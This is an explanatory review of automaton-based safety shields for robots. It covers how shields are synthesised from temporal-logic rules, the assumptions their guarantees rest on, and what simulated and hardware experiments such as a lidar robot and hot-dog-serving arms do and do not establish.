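# Hardware demonstrations of automaton-based safety shields on robots, and how much they establish

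## What an automaton-based shield is and what its guarantee assumes

A shield is a software component placed between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. The controller may be a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action, or a planner built on a language model. Nobody can yet inspect such controllers closely enough to prove them safe, but the proof for a shield concerns only the shield and a simplified model of the world, so it holds whatever actions the controller proposes.

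The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines mathematically. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) defined it for reactive systems, meaning programs and circuits that respond continually to inputs, and evaluated it on two hardware benchmarks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. All the experiments in that paper were run in simulation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, still described applications in robotics and driving as first steps.

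### From a rule to an automaton

Work on a shield starts with the safety specification, the formal statement of what must never happen. Designers often write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order of events. An LTL formula contains propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the robot is touching the wall", and operators that place those facts in time. G means "at every step", X "at the next step", F "at some step, sooner or later" and U "until". For a wheeled robot that must not hit a wall, the whole specification can be

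G ¬touch

or in words: at every step, it is false that the robot touches the wall.

Other rules span several steps. In the running example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a water tank, and the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. This is still a safety rule in the technical sense, because any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The basic construction does not cover rules like "the robot eventually reaches its charger", because the robot might still arrive however long it has wandered, so no finite record can show that the rule was broken.

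Standard algorithms translate a safety formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them that tracks whether events so far comply with the formula. G ¬touch requires only two states, "compliant" and "violated", with a one-way transition from the first to the second when *touch* becomes true. The valve rule requires six states besides the error state, because the automaton has to record how long ago the valve last moved. The automaton takes a stream of true or false propositions as input, but a robot's sensors produce images and distances, so a separate step, called labelling, has to convert the sensor data into propositions.

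### Solving the safety game

The automaton alone can detect a violation only after it has happened. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. To build a shield that acts early enough, the designer needs an abstraction, a simplified finite model of the robot and its surroundings that lists the possible results of each action. For a mobile robot, this is often a grid.

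Suppose the robot works on a floor of twelve cells, arranged in columns A, B and C and in rows numbered by distance from the wall. Cells B1, B2, B3 and C2 are wet. At each step the robot can move to an adjoining cell or stop. On a dry cell it moves or stops as commanded. On a wet cell it may instead slide one cell toward the wall.

The designer combines the automaton with the grid. Each state of the combined model pairs a place with an automaton state, which here gives twelve compliant floor cells and one state for contact with the wall. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues report 602 states, which is six automaton states times a hundred water levels, plus two special states.

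The designer uses this combined model to solve a safety game, which treats the environment, such as a wet floor, as an opponent. The robot picks a command, and the opponent picks the worst of the possible outcomes. Planning against the worst outcome makes the result hold whichever of them occurs.

The calculation runs backwards. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Then, for each k,

D₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Dₖ ∪ { s : every action in s has at least one outcome in Dₖ }.

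The calculation marks a state as dangerous if every command could lead to a state already known to be dangerous. It repeats this step until it finds no new dangerous states, which must happen eventually because the model is finite. The states left unmarked at this fixpoint form the winning region, from which the robot can always stay safe. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computing time grows linearly with the size of the model.

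| Distance from wall | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | dry, safe | dry, safe | dry, safe |
| 3 | dry, safe | wet, dangerous from round 3 | dry, safe |
| 2 | dry, safe | wet, dangerous from round 2 | wet, safe |
| 1 | dry, safe | wet, dangerous from round 1 | dry, safe |

At the start, the dangerous set contains only contact with the wall. Round 1 adds B1, because a slide from there ends at the wall whatever the robot commands. A1 and C1 are equally close to the wall, but they are dry, so the robot can stop on them. Round 2 adds B2, because a slide from there leads to B1. C2 is also wet and two cells from the wall, but it stays out of the set because a slide from there ends on C1, which is dry. Round 3 adds B3. Round 4 adds nothing, because B4 is dry and a robot there can stop or turn aside. The nine remaining cells are the winning region.

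In each state, the shield allows an action if and only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. On B4, it blocks the move toward the wall, even though three cells separate the robot from it. It also blocks every move from the other columns into B1, B2 or B3, and the last step into the wall from A1 and C1. It allows all other moves. A cruder rule, such as "stop when the wall is one cell away", would leave the robot sliding on B1. Besides safety, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking it would leave a chance of violation that no later choice could remove.

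### A list of safe actions, or a correction

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In preemptive shielding, as Alshiekh and colleagues call it, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. On B4 the list would contain "left", "right" and "stop". In what they call post-posed shielding, the policy chooses freely, and the shield passes on a safe choice unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. More recent papers, including *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), use the terms pre-shield and post-shield.

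A shield that gives the policy a list of safe actions leaves the final decision to the policy, but it works only with learning algorithms that accept a mask of forbidden actions. A shield that overwrites unsafe actions works with any controller, including one that is already trained and takes no account of the shield. It is therefore easier to use on a robot with a ready-made controller. The shorter, 2018 conference version of the work by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only this kind. However, overwriting actions during training can distort what the policy learns from its rewards, and someone has to decide what replaces a blocked action. The replacement may be a fixed "stop", the safest action available, or the next safe action in the policy's ranking.

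### Never, or rarely enough

The shield for the wet floor gives an absolute guarantee that, within the model, the robot never touches the wall, however it slides. To ensure this, the shield keeps three cells closed even if slides are rare. Könighofer and colleagues regard absolute guarantees as sometimes unrealistic, because if a designer assumes that every sensor and actuator may fail at any moment, no action is safe.

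A probabilistic shield instead uses the probability that the robot will eventually break the rule if it takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. It blocks the action if that risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer set the chance of slipping at 0.1 in one of their simulated grids and tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With the same numbers on the wet floor, a robot on B1 that heads sideways for dry ground hits the wall with probability 0.1. From B2 it would have to slip twice in a row, so the risk is 0.01, and from B3 the risk is 0.001. A threshold of 0.001 therefore lets the robot enter B3, and a threshold of 0.01 lets it enter B2 as well. Stopping on B2 for one step before leaving raises the risk to 0.019, nearly twice that of leaving at once.

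A risk threshold can leave a robot with no permitted action. Under the 0.01 threshold, this happens when the robot enters B2 and slides to B1, where even the best action carries a risk of 0.1. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls such states "stuck". When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least unsafe one. An earlier design, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), blocks an action only if it is too much riskier than the safest one available, so some action always remains, though it may be risky.

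The shield evaluates each step separately, so it lets a robot move from A2 into B2 any number of times, at a 1% risk of hitting the wall each time. After 100 such moves, the probability that the robot has hit the wall is about 63%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this as a clear downside of the usual design. The alternative, a shield that tracks the risks already taken, is harder to compute and blocks more actions. They also point out that an event with a tiny probability at every step becomes practically certain in the long run, which is why probabilistic guarantees often cover only a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

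### The guarantee is a conditional

The safety proof for the absolute shield is short. The robot starts in the winning region, which contains no violations. From every state in that region, at least one action keeps the robot there whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only such actions. The robot therefore never leaves the region and never commits a violation.

The shield's guarantee assumes that the environment does only what the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues build this assumption into the game used to construct the shield. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the game moves to what they call a paradise state, where the robot wins permanently. They argue that a shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. Their proof therefore shows that the robot can violate the rule only after the abstraction has turned out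 to be wrong. If the construction is followed literally, the shield permits every action from the moment the robot slides on a cell that the abstraction lists as dry.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise existing shields for treating the abstraction as fixed and correct. In their example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then set off an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and a shield exists under that assumption. If both occur, one rule requires the pump to run and the other forbids it, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Their method detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and computes a new shield from a weakened specification.

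For a physical robot, the guarantee assumes that the specification, the labelling, the motion model, the timing and the execution of commands are all correct. If these five assumptions hold and the robot starts inside the winning region, it never breaks the rule. The starting point is easy to check in advance, but any of the five assumptions can fail on a real robot.

The specification has to cover the harm that people care about, because the shield guarantees only that the specification is met. A robot can satisfy G ¬touch ("never touch") and still run over a hand resting on the floor if the definition of "touch" leaves out that kind of contact.

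Labelling fails when, for example, glare on the camera leads the robot's software to place it on A2 while it stands on B2. The shield then looks up the wrong cell and allows the wrong actions. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled data to estimate how often perception confuses one state with another, with a confidence interval around each error rate. Their shield allows only actions that are likely enough to be safe under every estimate of the robot's position consistent with those intervals. Their guarantee is weaker than the original because it covers a limited number of steps and holds with high probability, provided the true error rates lie inside the intervals. The true rates may fall outside them if the robot works under different lighting from that in the data.

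If somebody spills oil on A2, which the map shows as dry, the motion model becomes wrong. For an absolute shield, the model must include every movement that can really occur, though extra movements only make the shield stricter. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that a shielded agent may break its specification if the model's structure, meaning which transitions are possible, differs from that of the true system. A probabilistic shield also needs the correct transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to learn them, with a stated confidence, from samples of every action in every state. The samples came from a simulator, and sampling this way on a real robot would include the actions the shield is meant to prevent.

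The guarantee also depends on timing. If the camera image is half a second old when the shield checks it, a robot moving at one metre per second has already travelled another half metre. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* that earlier shields left such delays out of the analysis. Their shield accounts for every place a pedestrian could have reached during the delay. This widens the safety margin and replaces the assumption of no delay with a milder one, that the delay never exceeds a known maximum.

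Finally, the guarantee assumes correct execution, meaning that the motors carry out the command the shield approved. This assumption fails if the shield orders a stop and the radio link loses the message. A designer can account for some execution faults in the motion model instead, as Pranger and Könighofer do with "sticky" actions, which the agent may unintentionally repeat several times. The assumption also covers the shield's own program, because proofs commonly use exact real numbers and processors do not. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes to close this gap with software that generates machine code together with a chain of proofs.

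Each of these refinements replaces an assumption with a weaker one. Some assumption about the physical world always remains.

### What a trial on hardware can test

The theorem is already proved, so a trial on a real robot can neither confirm nor refute it. A collision would show that at least one of the five assumptions failed during that trial.

Engineers have long warned against confusing a model with the physical system it describes. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that any definitive statement about the safety of a system is really a statement about a model of it, and carries over to the physical system only if the model is faithful. Platzer makes the same point by noting that renaming the file containing a computer-checked safety proof for a bouncing ball to "car" makes no car safer. The proof is of little use even for real balls, because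 it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. Under that assumption, the theorem that the ball never rises above its starting height is valid. Platzer also derives from the proof a runtime monitor, a formula that compares measured motion with the model. A real ball rebounds more slowly than it lands, so a single bounce violates the monitor and shows that the assumption is false.

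Mitsch and Platzer (2018) state in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that only measurement can establish whether a model faithfully represents the effects of actuators and environment. Hardware trials provide such measurements, but how much they establish depends on how the experimenters set them up. If ceiling cameras track markers on the robot to within a millimetre, the labels will almost certainly be right, and the trial reveals little about labelling with the robot's own sensors. If the team has swept and mapped the floor, the motion model has had little chance to fail. If the policy never proposes an unsafe action, the shield never intervenes, so a trial without safety violations provides almost no evidence about the shield.

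For each demonstration, we can ask whether the experimenters took each of the five assumptions for granted, arranged for it to hold, or tested it. They took an assumption for granted if they relied on it without measuring it. They arranged it if they prepared the room, the objects, the speed or the sensors so that it would hold. They tested it only if it could have failed during the trials and they would have noticed. For example, a team that repeatedly steers its robot toward a wall on a clean laboratory floor, with ceiling cameras for position, has tested timing and execution, arranged the labelling and the motion model, and taken the specification for granted.

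## What surveys and simulated experiments report

Most trials of shields so far have been in simulation. Experimenters can compute the shield from the same rules that move the simulated robot, read the robot's exact position from memory and pause the simulation while the shield calculates. The assumptions about labelling, motion, timing and execution then hold by construction. Such trials can still show whether a shield helps or hinders a policy, and some have exposed faults in the shields themselves.

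### Applications named in the surveys

The November 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives applications one short paragraph. Könighofer and colleagues write that researchers first tried shielded learning in computer games and turned to robotics and driving only recently. They cite one robotics paper, a study of a flexible surgical arm by Ji and colleagues (2021), and one driving paper, *SHARP* by Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021). Several of the reviewers helped invent shielding, so they probably knew most of the work published under that name, but a magazine article for computer scientists in general has no room for a full list.

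*Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Arana-Arexolaleiba, Odriozola Olalde and Zamalloa, 2023) compares the available kinds of shield and the risks that remain with each. It starts from the observation that learning algorithms do well in simulation, but nobody can yet guarantee the same results in physical applications, especially near people.

A wider search finds more robot demonstrations but no additional shields. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of formal specifications with learned robot policies and describes about a dozen works as having run on physical robots. In most of these, the specification influences what the policy learns or generates. Li and colleagues (2017, 2019) trained robot arms with rewards derived from temporal logic. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) taught a PR-2, a two-armed research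 robot, to pour, and Wang and colleagues (2022, 2024) trained robots for multi-stage manipulation tasks. Liu and colleagues (2023) deployed a mobile robot, and Feng and colleagues (2024) tested two methods on four-legged robots.

The other physical trials in the survey concern safety during operation. Bansal and colleagues (2020) calculated where people might walk next and how likely each place was, then used this to steer a robot around them. Three groups tested run-time monitors on one-armed and two-armed robots in 2024. A monitor checks for errors and can halt the robot so that a person can step in, whereas a shield also supplies a safe action.

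Manganaris and colleagues do not describe any of these physical trials as using a shield computed from an automaton, and their survey has no category for shielding. But they give most works only a line or two, so they could have left out a shield-like part of a larger system. The closest method they describe is by Wu and colleagues (2025), who translate natural-language instructions into an automaton and restrict a planner to action sequences the automaton accepts. The survey does not mention a physical robot in connection with this method.

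One reason for the scarcity may be that such a shield requires a finite model. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption that a discrete abstraction can represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". They are describing methods that verify a policy before it is used, but an automaton-based shield relies on the same kind of abstraction. They add that the number of states explodes as the abstraction grows. Könighofer and colleagues respond to the concern about size by arguing that the model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or a delivery's destination. They report methods that handle billions of states but concede that real applications may require far more.

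A robot soon reaches that limit. Four quantities, each divided into 200 steps, already give 1.6 billion combinations, and an arm with six joints has twelve such quantities, an angle and a speed for each joint.

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer wrote that shielding "has not seen a lot of applications in RL research yet", referring to all reinforcement learning (RL) research, including work in simulation. They blamed two practical obstacles. The only tool they knew of for computing shields in probabilistic environments was their own program, Tempest, which users had to run from a command line and whose output they had to convert by hand. Users also had to describe the environment in a specialist modelling language that few people in RL know. Their new toolkit removes the first obstacle and, for a family of grid worlds, the second. They plan to add automatic translation from Isaac Lab, a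 robotics simulator.

### The driving study

Hu and colleagues simulated an autonomous car trying to overtake a human-driven car on a highway. They computed its shield with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which doesn't use an automaton. This method solves a game much like the safety game, but over continuous positions and speeds, with the human driver as the opponent. Four numbers describe the state of the game: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed, and the sideways position of each. The autonomous car fails if it leaves the road, or if it is within 5.5 metres of the other car lengthwise and within 2 metres sideways at the same time.

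The calculation produces a safe set, which serves as the winning region, and an emergency manoeuvre for each state in that set. If a command could take the car out of the set, the shield replaces it with the emergency manoeuvre for the car's current state.

The drawback of avoiding an abstraction into cells is computing time. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the traditional way of solving the underlying equation still uses a numerical grid, and that the computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

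A planner that takes no account of its shield keeps triggering emergency manoeuvres that make driving less efficient, so Hu and colleagues built one that predicts when the shield would take over and tries to avoid those situations. They tested it in simulation on a highway and at an intersection, using 50 recorded trajectories of human drivers for each, taken from a public dataset released by the self-driving company Waymo. Recorded drivers cannot respond to the simulated car, so they added 50 highway runs with a simulated driver who could. On average, the new planner improved performance by at least 16% over the best existing method in every setting.

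The trials provide little evidence of how well the shield protects anyone. Every planner in the comparison had the same shield, and the trials measured only the cost of the drive and the share of time the shield was in control. Without an unshielded group or a count of collisions, they cannot show how many crashes the shield prevented.

All the runs were simulated on a laptop in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, with no physical vehicle. The simulated cars followed a more detailed model than the one used for planning, which introduced a modest mismatch between planned and simulated motion. The labelling was perfect, however, because the method assumes that the car accurately observes the traffic state and the human's past actions, an assumption Hu and colleagues themselves call "often unrealistic".

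### Experiments in grid worlds

The two demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* are even simpler. In each, a delivery drone moves between cells on a two-dimensional grid, and a shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid world in which a drone has to reach its target without hitting a building or another drone. The shield treats the other drone as an opponent that is trying to collide, so its guarantee is absolute. Könighofer and colleagues trained policies with and without the shield and averaged the results over five runs. They rewarded the drone for reaching the target and penalised it for every collision and, slightly, for every step. The shielded drone never collided and learned the task much faster. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward, but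 it collided many times first. The plots cover about 100,000 simulated steps, and their axis for accumulated violations goes up to 1,500.

In the other grid world, each cell has its own wind direction and a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone that way. An absolute guarantee would rule out any route on which a series of gusts could cause a crash, so the researchers used probabilistic shields, which limit the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The 0.03 shield keeps the drone roughly two gusts away from a wall, because a single gust into a neighbouring building has a probability of 0.05, which is above the limit, and two gusts in a row have a probability of only 0.0025.

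Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest path, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a shield threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during the roughly 400,000 training steps. The two shields that tolerated some risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than either the strictest shield or no shield.

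Pranger and Könighofer found a larger difference in a grid world with a patrolling adversary, again averaging over five runs. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent soon learned to reach its goal and avoided the adversary. Without a shield, it never learned to evade the adversary, and the number of times it was caught rose throughout training.

The results about learning are real findings, because the theory doesn't establish whether a shield will speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, since a policy sometimes benefits from experience of unsafe states. The absence of collisions under an absolute shield is much less informative, because the theorem already implies it when the simulated world matches the model. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit generates the shield's model automatically from the simulated grid, so the two agree by construction.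 For any other environment, the user has to write a function that translates observations into states of the model, which makes labelling errors possible again.

### A lidar-guided robot and shields over continuous quantities

Grid cells are a poor fit for a robot whose speed and turning rate can take any value. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Corsi and colleagues designed a shield that works directly with measured quantities and tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a target in an unknown arena without a map. The robot knows its own position and uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, to detect obstacles in 23 directions about 15 degrees apart.

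Their specification uses an extension of LTL in which inequalities between real numbers take the place of simple propositions. The rule for moving forward, applied to each beam at the front, is

if l · |cos θ| ≤ W/2, then a + H < l · |sin θ|.

l is the distance the beam measures, θ is the beam's angle from the robot's left–right axis after the robot has turned, W is the robot's width, a is the length of the proposed step, and H accounts for the sensor's position on the body. The condition before the comma identifies obstacles in the robot's path, and the rest keeps the step short enough for the robot to stop in front of them.

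Suppose the robot is 0.4 metres wide and H is 0.1 metres. If the beam pointing straight ahead measures 0.5 metres, the step must be shorter than 0.4 metres. If a beam at 60 degrees measures the same distance, the obstacle lies 0.25 metres to the side, which is more than half the robot's width, so the rule sets no limit. Similar rules cover reversing and turning.

These rules look only one step ahead. That is enough in the simulation, where the robot turns, moves and stops without momentum, but a heavy robot would need room to brake.

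Several such rules together can leave a robot with no permitted action. Kim and colleagues therefore check before deployment that the specification is realizable, meaning that for every possible sensor reading and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. No algorithm can decide this for every formula about real numbers over time, so the researchers restrict themselves to formulas for which one can. They do so by assuming that the present state and the chosen action exactly determine the next values of the relevant quantities, which would not hold if a wheel slipped.

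The shield was tested on five policies, with 500 runs for each entry in the table below. Two policies were fully trained, and two were taken partway through training. The fifth was a fully trained policy run without its lidar data, which the shield still received.

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | All rules, closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% reached target, 3% collided | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
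| Expert B | 88%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Moderate A | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| Moderate B | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Expert A without lidar | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

The collision rules alone eliminated collisions but hardly changed the success rates of the four sighted policies. Runs that would have ended in a crash now ended with the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. With the blind policy, this happened in about 60% of runs. To prevent these loops, Kim and colleagues added a rule that forbids the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. They also had the shield replace an unsafe action with the safe one closest to the turn the policy had chosen. Together these changes raised the blind policy's success rate from 40% to 69%.

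The blind policy tests the shield hardest because it constantly proposes unsafe actions. It was also the only policy that still had collisions when shielded, in about 1% of runs once the loop rule was active. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lidar missed and say that more beams would prevent them. At a distance of one metre, beams 15 degrees apart leave gaps of about 26 centimetres, enough for a table leg or a person's ankle. The shield followed its rules correctly, but those rules apply to lidar readings, and an obstacle between two beams appears in none of them. This labelling failure occurred in a simulation with otherwise ideal conditions.

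In another simulated task, four agents cross a shared space and always know one another's positions. The shield reduced the collision rate from 35–49% to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66% to at least 93%. The policies had not been trained to avoid collisions, so the improvement looks larger than it would for a competent policy. In the lidar task, the researchers also trained policies with an explicit penalty for unsafe behaviour, and these still collided in 5% to 9% of runs without a shield.

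Kim and colleagues did not run these experiments on a physical robot. Their method cannot yet guarantee an answer in real time, which is the only requirement it fails to meet in their own comparison of methods. In the simulation, the robot waits until the shield has chosen an action.

### Faults that clean trials missed

The check for realizability also shows that uneventful runs prove little. The loop rule stores recent positions and actions, and the robot can run out of permitted moves if the memory is long and the rule distinguishes only a few kinds of action. Kim and colleagues tried several settings for 500 episodes each without first checking realizability. With a memory of 100 entries and the coarsest division of actions, the shield had no permitted action left in 336 of the 500 episodes. With the same memory and the finest division, this never happened, although the formal check showed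 that it could.

Testing can likewise miss faults in policies. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies for a simulated navigation task and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials. A verification program then searched their neural networks mathematically for inputs that lead to unsafe actions, and found such inputs for all five.

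In a further evaluation without a shield, the five policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are rates per trial, a policy that collides 0.33% of the time has about a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. With a shield, which replaced between 5% and 11% of the actions, the collision rate was zero for all five.

That protection made the program 31 to 40 times slower, because the shield had to check every action, including the large majority it left unchanged. Corsi and colleagues note that many real-time applications could not tolerate such a delay. They propose running the shield only in situations where the verification program could not prove the policy safe.

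## Two robot arms that cook and serve a hot dog

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (2019), Li, Serlin and colleagues had a Jaco, an arm with seven joints, grill a sausage and assemble a hot dog, and a Baxter, a two-armed robot, serve it. Manganaris and colleagues list this physical trial for its rewards, but it also had a layer that works much like a shield. An automaton supplied both the rewards for learning and the safety rules. The researchers enforced the rules with control barrier functions rather than by solving a safety game. These functions adjust a robot's commands so that its continuous state stays inside a safe set. The hardware result is therefore evidence about the automaton and barrier functions together, and little evidence about a shield synthesized from an automaton alone.

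### A task language for finite runs

Li and colleagues wrote the tasks, the safety rules and some background knowledge in truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). This relative of LTL describes finite runs rather than infinite ones, so it suits tasks that end. Its basic facts are inequalities between measured quantities, as in the rules for the lidar-guided robot.

Because of these inequalities, every formula has a numerical value as well as a truth value. This number, called robustness, is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't, and its size measures by how much. For example, the formula F(s < 4) means "at some step, s is below 4". In a run where s is 6, 5, 3 and 7, the margins (4 − s) are −2, −1, 1 and −3. The robustness is the largest margin, 1, because one good step is enough to satisfy the formula. For two facts joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller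 of their two values.

The cooking task is a recipe written in this language: turn on the grill, put the sausage on it, return to the home position, wait, put the sausage in the bun, apply ketchup, turn off the grill and return home again. The background knowledge includes facts, such as "the gripper cannot be open and closed at once", and the requirement that the robot's hand stay in a safe region. Before any training, a program checks whether the task contradicts this knowledge. The knowledge also simplifies the automaton by ruling out some impossible transitions.

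### The serving rule and its automaton

Baxter's rule in English is that it must eventually serve, and must not serve until the sensors have detected both a hot dog and a customer. In the notation used for shields, this is

F serve ∧ (¬serve U (ready ∧ customer)).

The part after ∧ is a safety rule, and the part before it is a goal, like reaching a charger. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019), a simulation-based forerunner of the hot-dog work, likewise distinguishes not satisfying a formula from violating it. It defines a violation as entering a state from which the robot can never satisfy the formula. The automaton represents such states as a trap, with no path to the final state.

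The researchers' serving automaton has 8 states and 22 transitions, and their cooking automaton has 22 states and 43 transitions. Four states are enough to show the serving rule's logic.

| Present state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The hot dog or the customer is missing, and Baxter does not serve | Waiting |
| Waiting | Both are present, and Baxter has not yet served | Released |
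| Waiting | Baxter serves although the hot dog or the customer is missing | Trap |
| Released | Baxter has not yet served | Released |
| Released | Baxter serves | Done |

Suppose the Jaco finishes a hot dog before anyone has asked for one. The proposition *ready* becomes true and *customer* stays false, so the automaton remains in Waiting. If Baxter delivered the hot dog now, the automaton would enter the trap. When a customer appears, the automaton moves to Released, and it moves to Done once Baxter delivers the hot dog.

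As worded, the rule permanently releases Baxter once a customer arrives. If the customer leaves a second later, the automaton is already in Released, and nothing in the formula forbids serving to an empty place. To forbid that, a designer would have to require a customer to be present when Baxter serves.

### How the automaton guides learning

Handwritten rewards for long tasks often contain loopholes, so Li and colleagues compute the reward from the automaton instead. At each step, the program calculates the robustness of the condition on each transition out of the current state, except those into the trap, and uses the highest value as the reward. In the Released state, the reward therefore grows as Baxter gets closer to completing the delivery, which gives the policy useful feedback long before it first succeeds.

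Waiting needs different treatment because Baxter can neither cook the hot dog nor summon a customer. The researchers label each fact as one the robot can influence or one it cannot. When leaving a state depends only on facts the robot cannot influence, the reward is just a penalty for movement, so the robot learns to keep still.

The policy also takes the automaton's state as an input. Each training episode starts from a randomly chosen automaton state, so the Jaco can practise applying ketchup before it has learned to use the grill.

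None of this prevents a violation. Li and Belta point out that a learner guided only by such rewards has to enter the trap before it can learn to avoid it.

### The barrier function beneath the automaton

To keep the robot out of the trap, the program converts the conditions for entering it into limits on the robot's motion. In Waiting, the condition is that Baxter serves while the hot dog or the customer is missing. Baxter can influence only the serving, so the limit keeps it away from any position that counts as serving. In Released, that limit is removed, but the limits that keep Baxter's hand in the safe region remain.

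Li and colleagues illustrate the division of labour between the automaton and the barrier function with a robot on a flat floor that has to visit region A or B, then region C, and never region D. The barrier function at first closes off both C and D, but once the robot has been to A, the automaton changes state and C opens. The automaton alone records the visit to A, while the limit on how fast the robot may approach D comes only from the barrier function.

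A barrier function h gives each state of the robot a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a wall, h can be the distance between the wall and the robot's hand. In the version used for the hot dogs, every step has to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(present state),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. Suppose the hand is 20 centimetres from the wall and α is 0.25. After the next step, it must still be at least 15 centimetres away. If the policy proposes to move 8 centimetres toward the wall, the program adds 3 centimetres in the opposite direction, which is the smallest sufficient correction, and the hand moves 5 centimetres. The step after that can cover at most 3.75 centimetres, so the hand slows down and never arrives. Movement parallel to the wall passes unchanged. When several limits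 apply, an optimisation program finds the smallest correction that satisfies all of them.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this gradual correction with safety layers that override the controller only at the edge of the safe set. Those layers interfere less in principle, but the robot can move erratically if the controller keeps pushing it toward the edge.

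Looking one step ahead is enough here, as it was for the lidar-guided robot, because the researchers modelled the hand as moving at exactly the commanded velocity, without momentum. Wang and colleagues write that designers can construct barrier functions manually, with almost no computation, for systems with a suitable structure, but that limits on the commands make this harder.

Because blocking every possible violation at once may restrict the robot too much, Li and colleagues' program blocks only the one closest to happening at each step. In the floor example, it blocks whichever of C and D is nearer. The researchers note that blocking all violations at once would also be valid and would prevent them globally. When only the nearest violation is blocked, a large enough step away from D could in principle end in C. Small steps make this unlikely, but the guarantee then also depends on the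 step size.

Combining temporal logic with barrier functions also works without learning. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Srinivasan and Coogan, 2019) translates a temporal logic formula directly into a sequence of barrier-function problems and reports experiments on mobile robots. It also adds a priority scheme for cases where no command would satisfy all the constraints.

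### Results in simulation

All learning took place in V-REP, a robot simulator. The cooking policy trained for six hours and the serving policy for three, on a rented machine with eight virtual processors. The grill stayed in the same place, but the positions of the ketchup and three plates changed at random between episodes, as did whether a customer and a finished hot dog were present.

With the barrier functions active, their lowest recorded value stayed above zero throughout the training of both robots, so neither broke a safety rule. The researchers also trained policies without the barrier functions, ending the episode and deducting a penalty at each violation. Their violations became milder as training went on, but nothing ruled them out. The absence of violations by the protected robots is weak evidence, because the simulation largely matched the safety layer's motion model.

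The comparison of final policies is more informative. Li and colleagues trained each robot in four ways: with the automaton alone, with barrier functions added, with background knowledge added, and with both added. They then ran each policy for 30 simulated trials of up to 400 steps. They plot the success rates but give no percentages in the text. The barrier functions noticeably improved both robots' policies, because a robot without them also has to learn to avoid forbidden regions, and its episodes end early whenever it enters one. Background knowledge helped too, more in serving than in cooking, because the serving automaton has more branches to prune. Both robots did best with everything combined, according to Sheeley's *Robot Reinforcement*, an article from Boston University, where the work was done.

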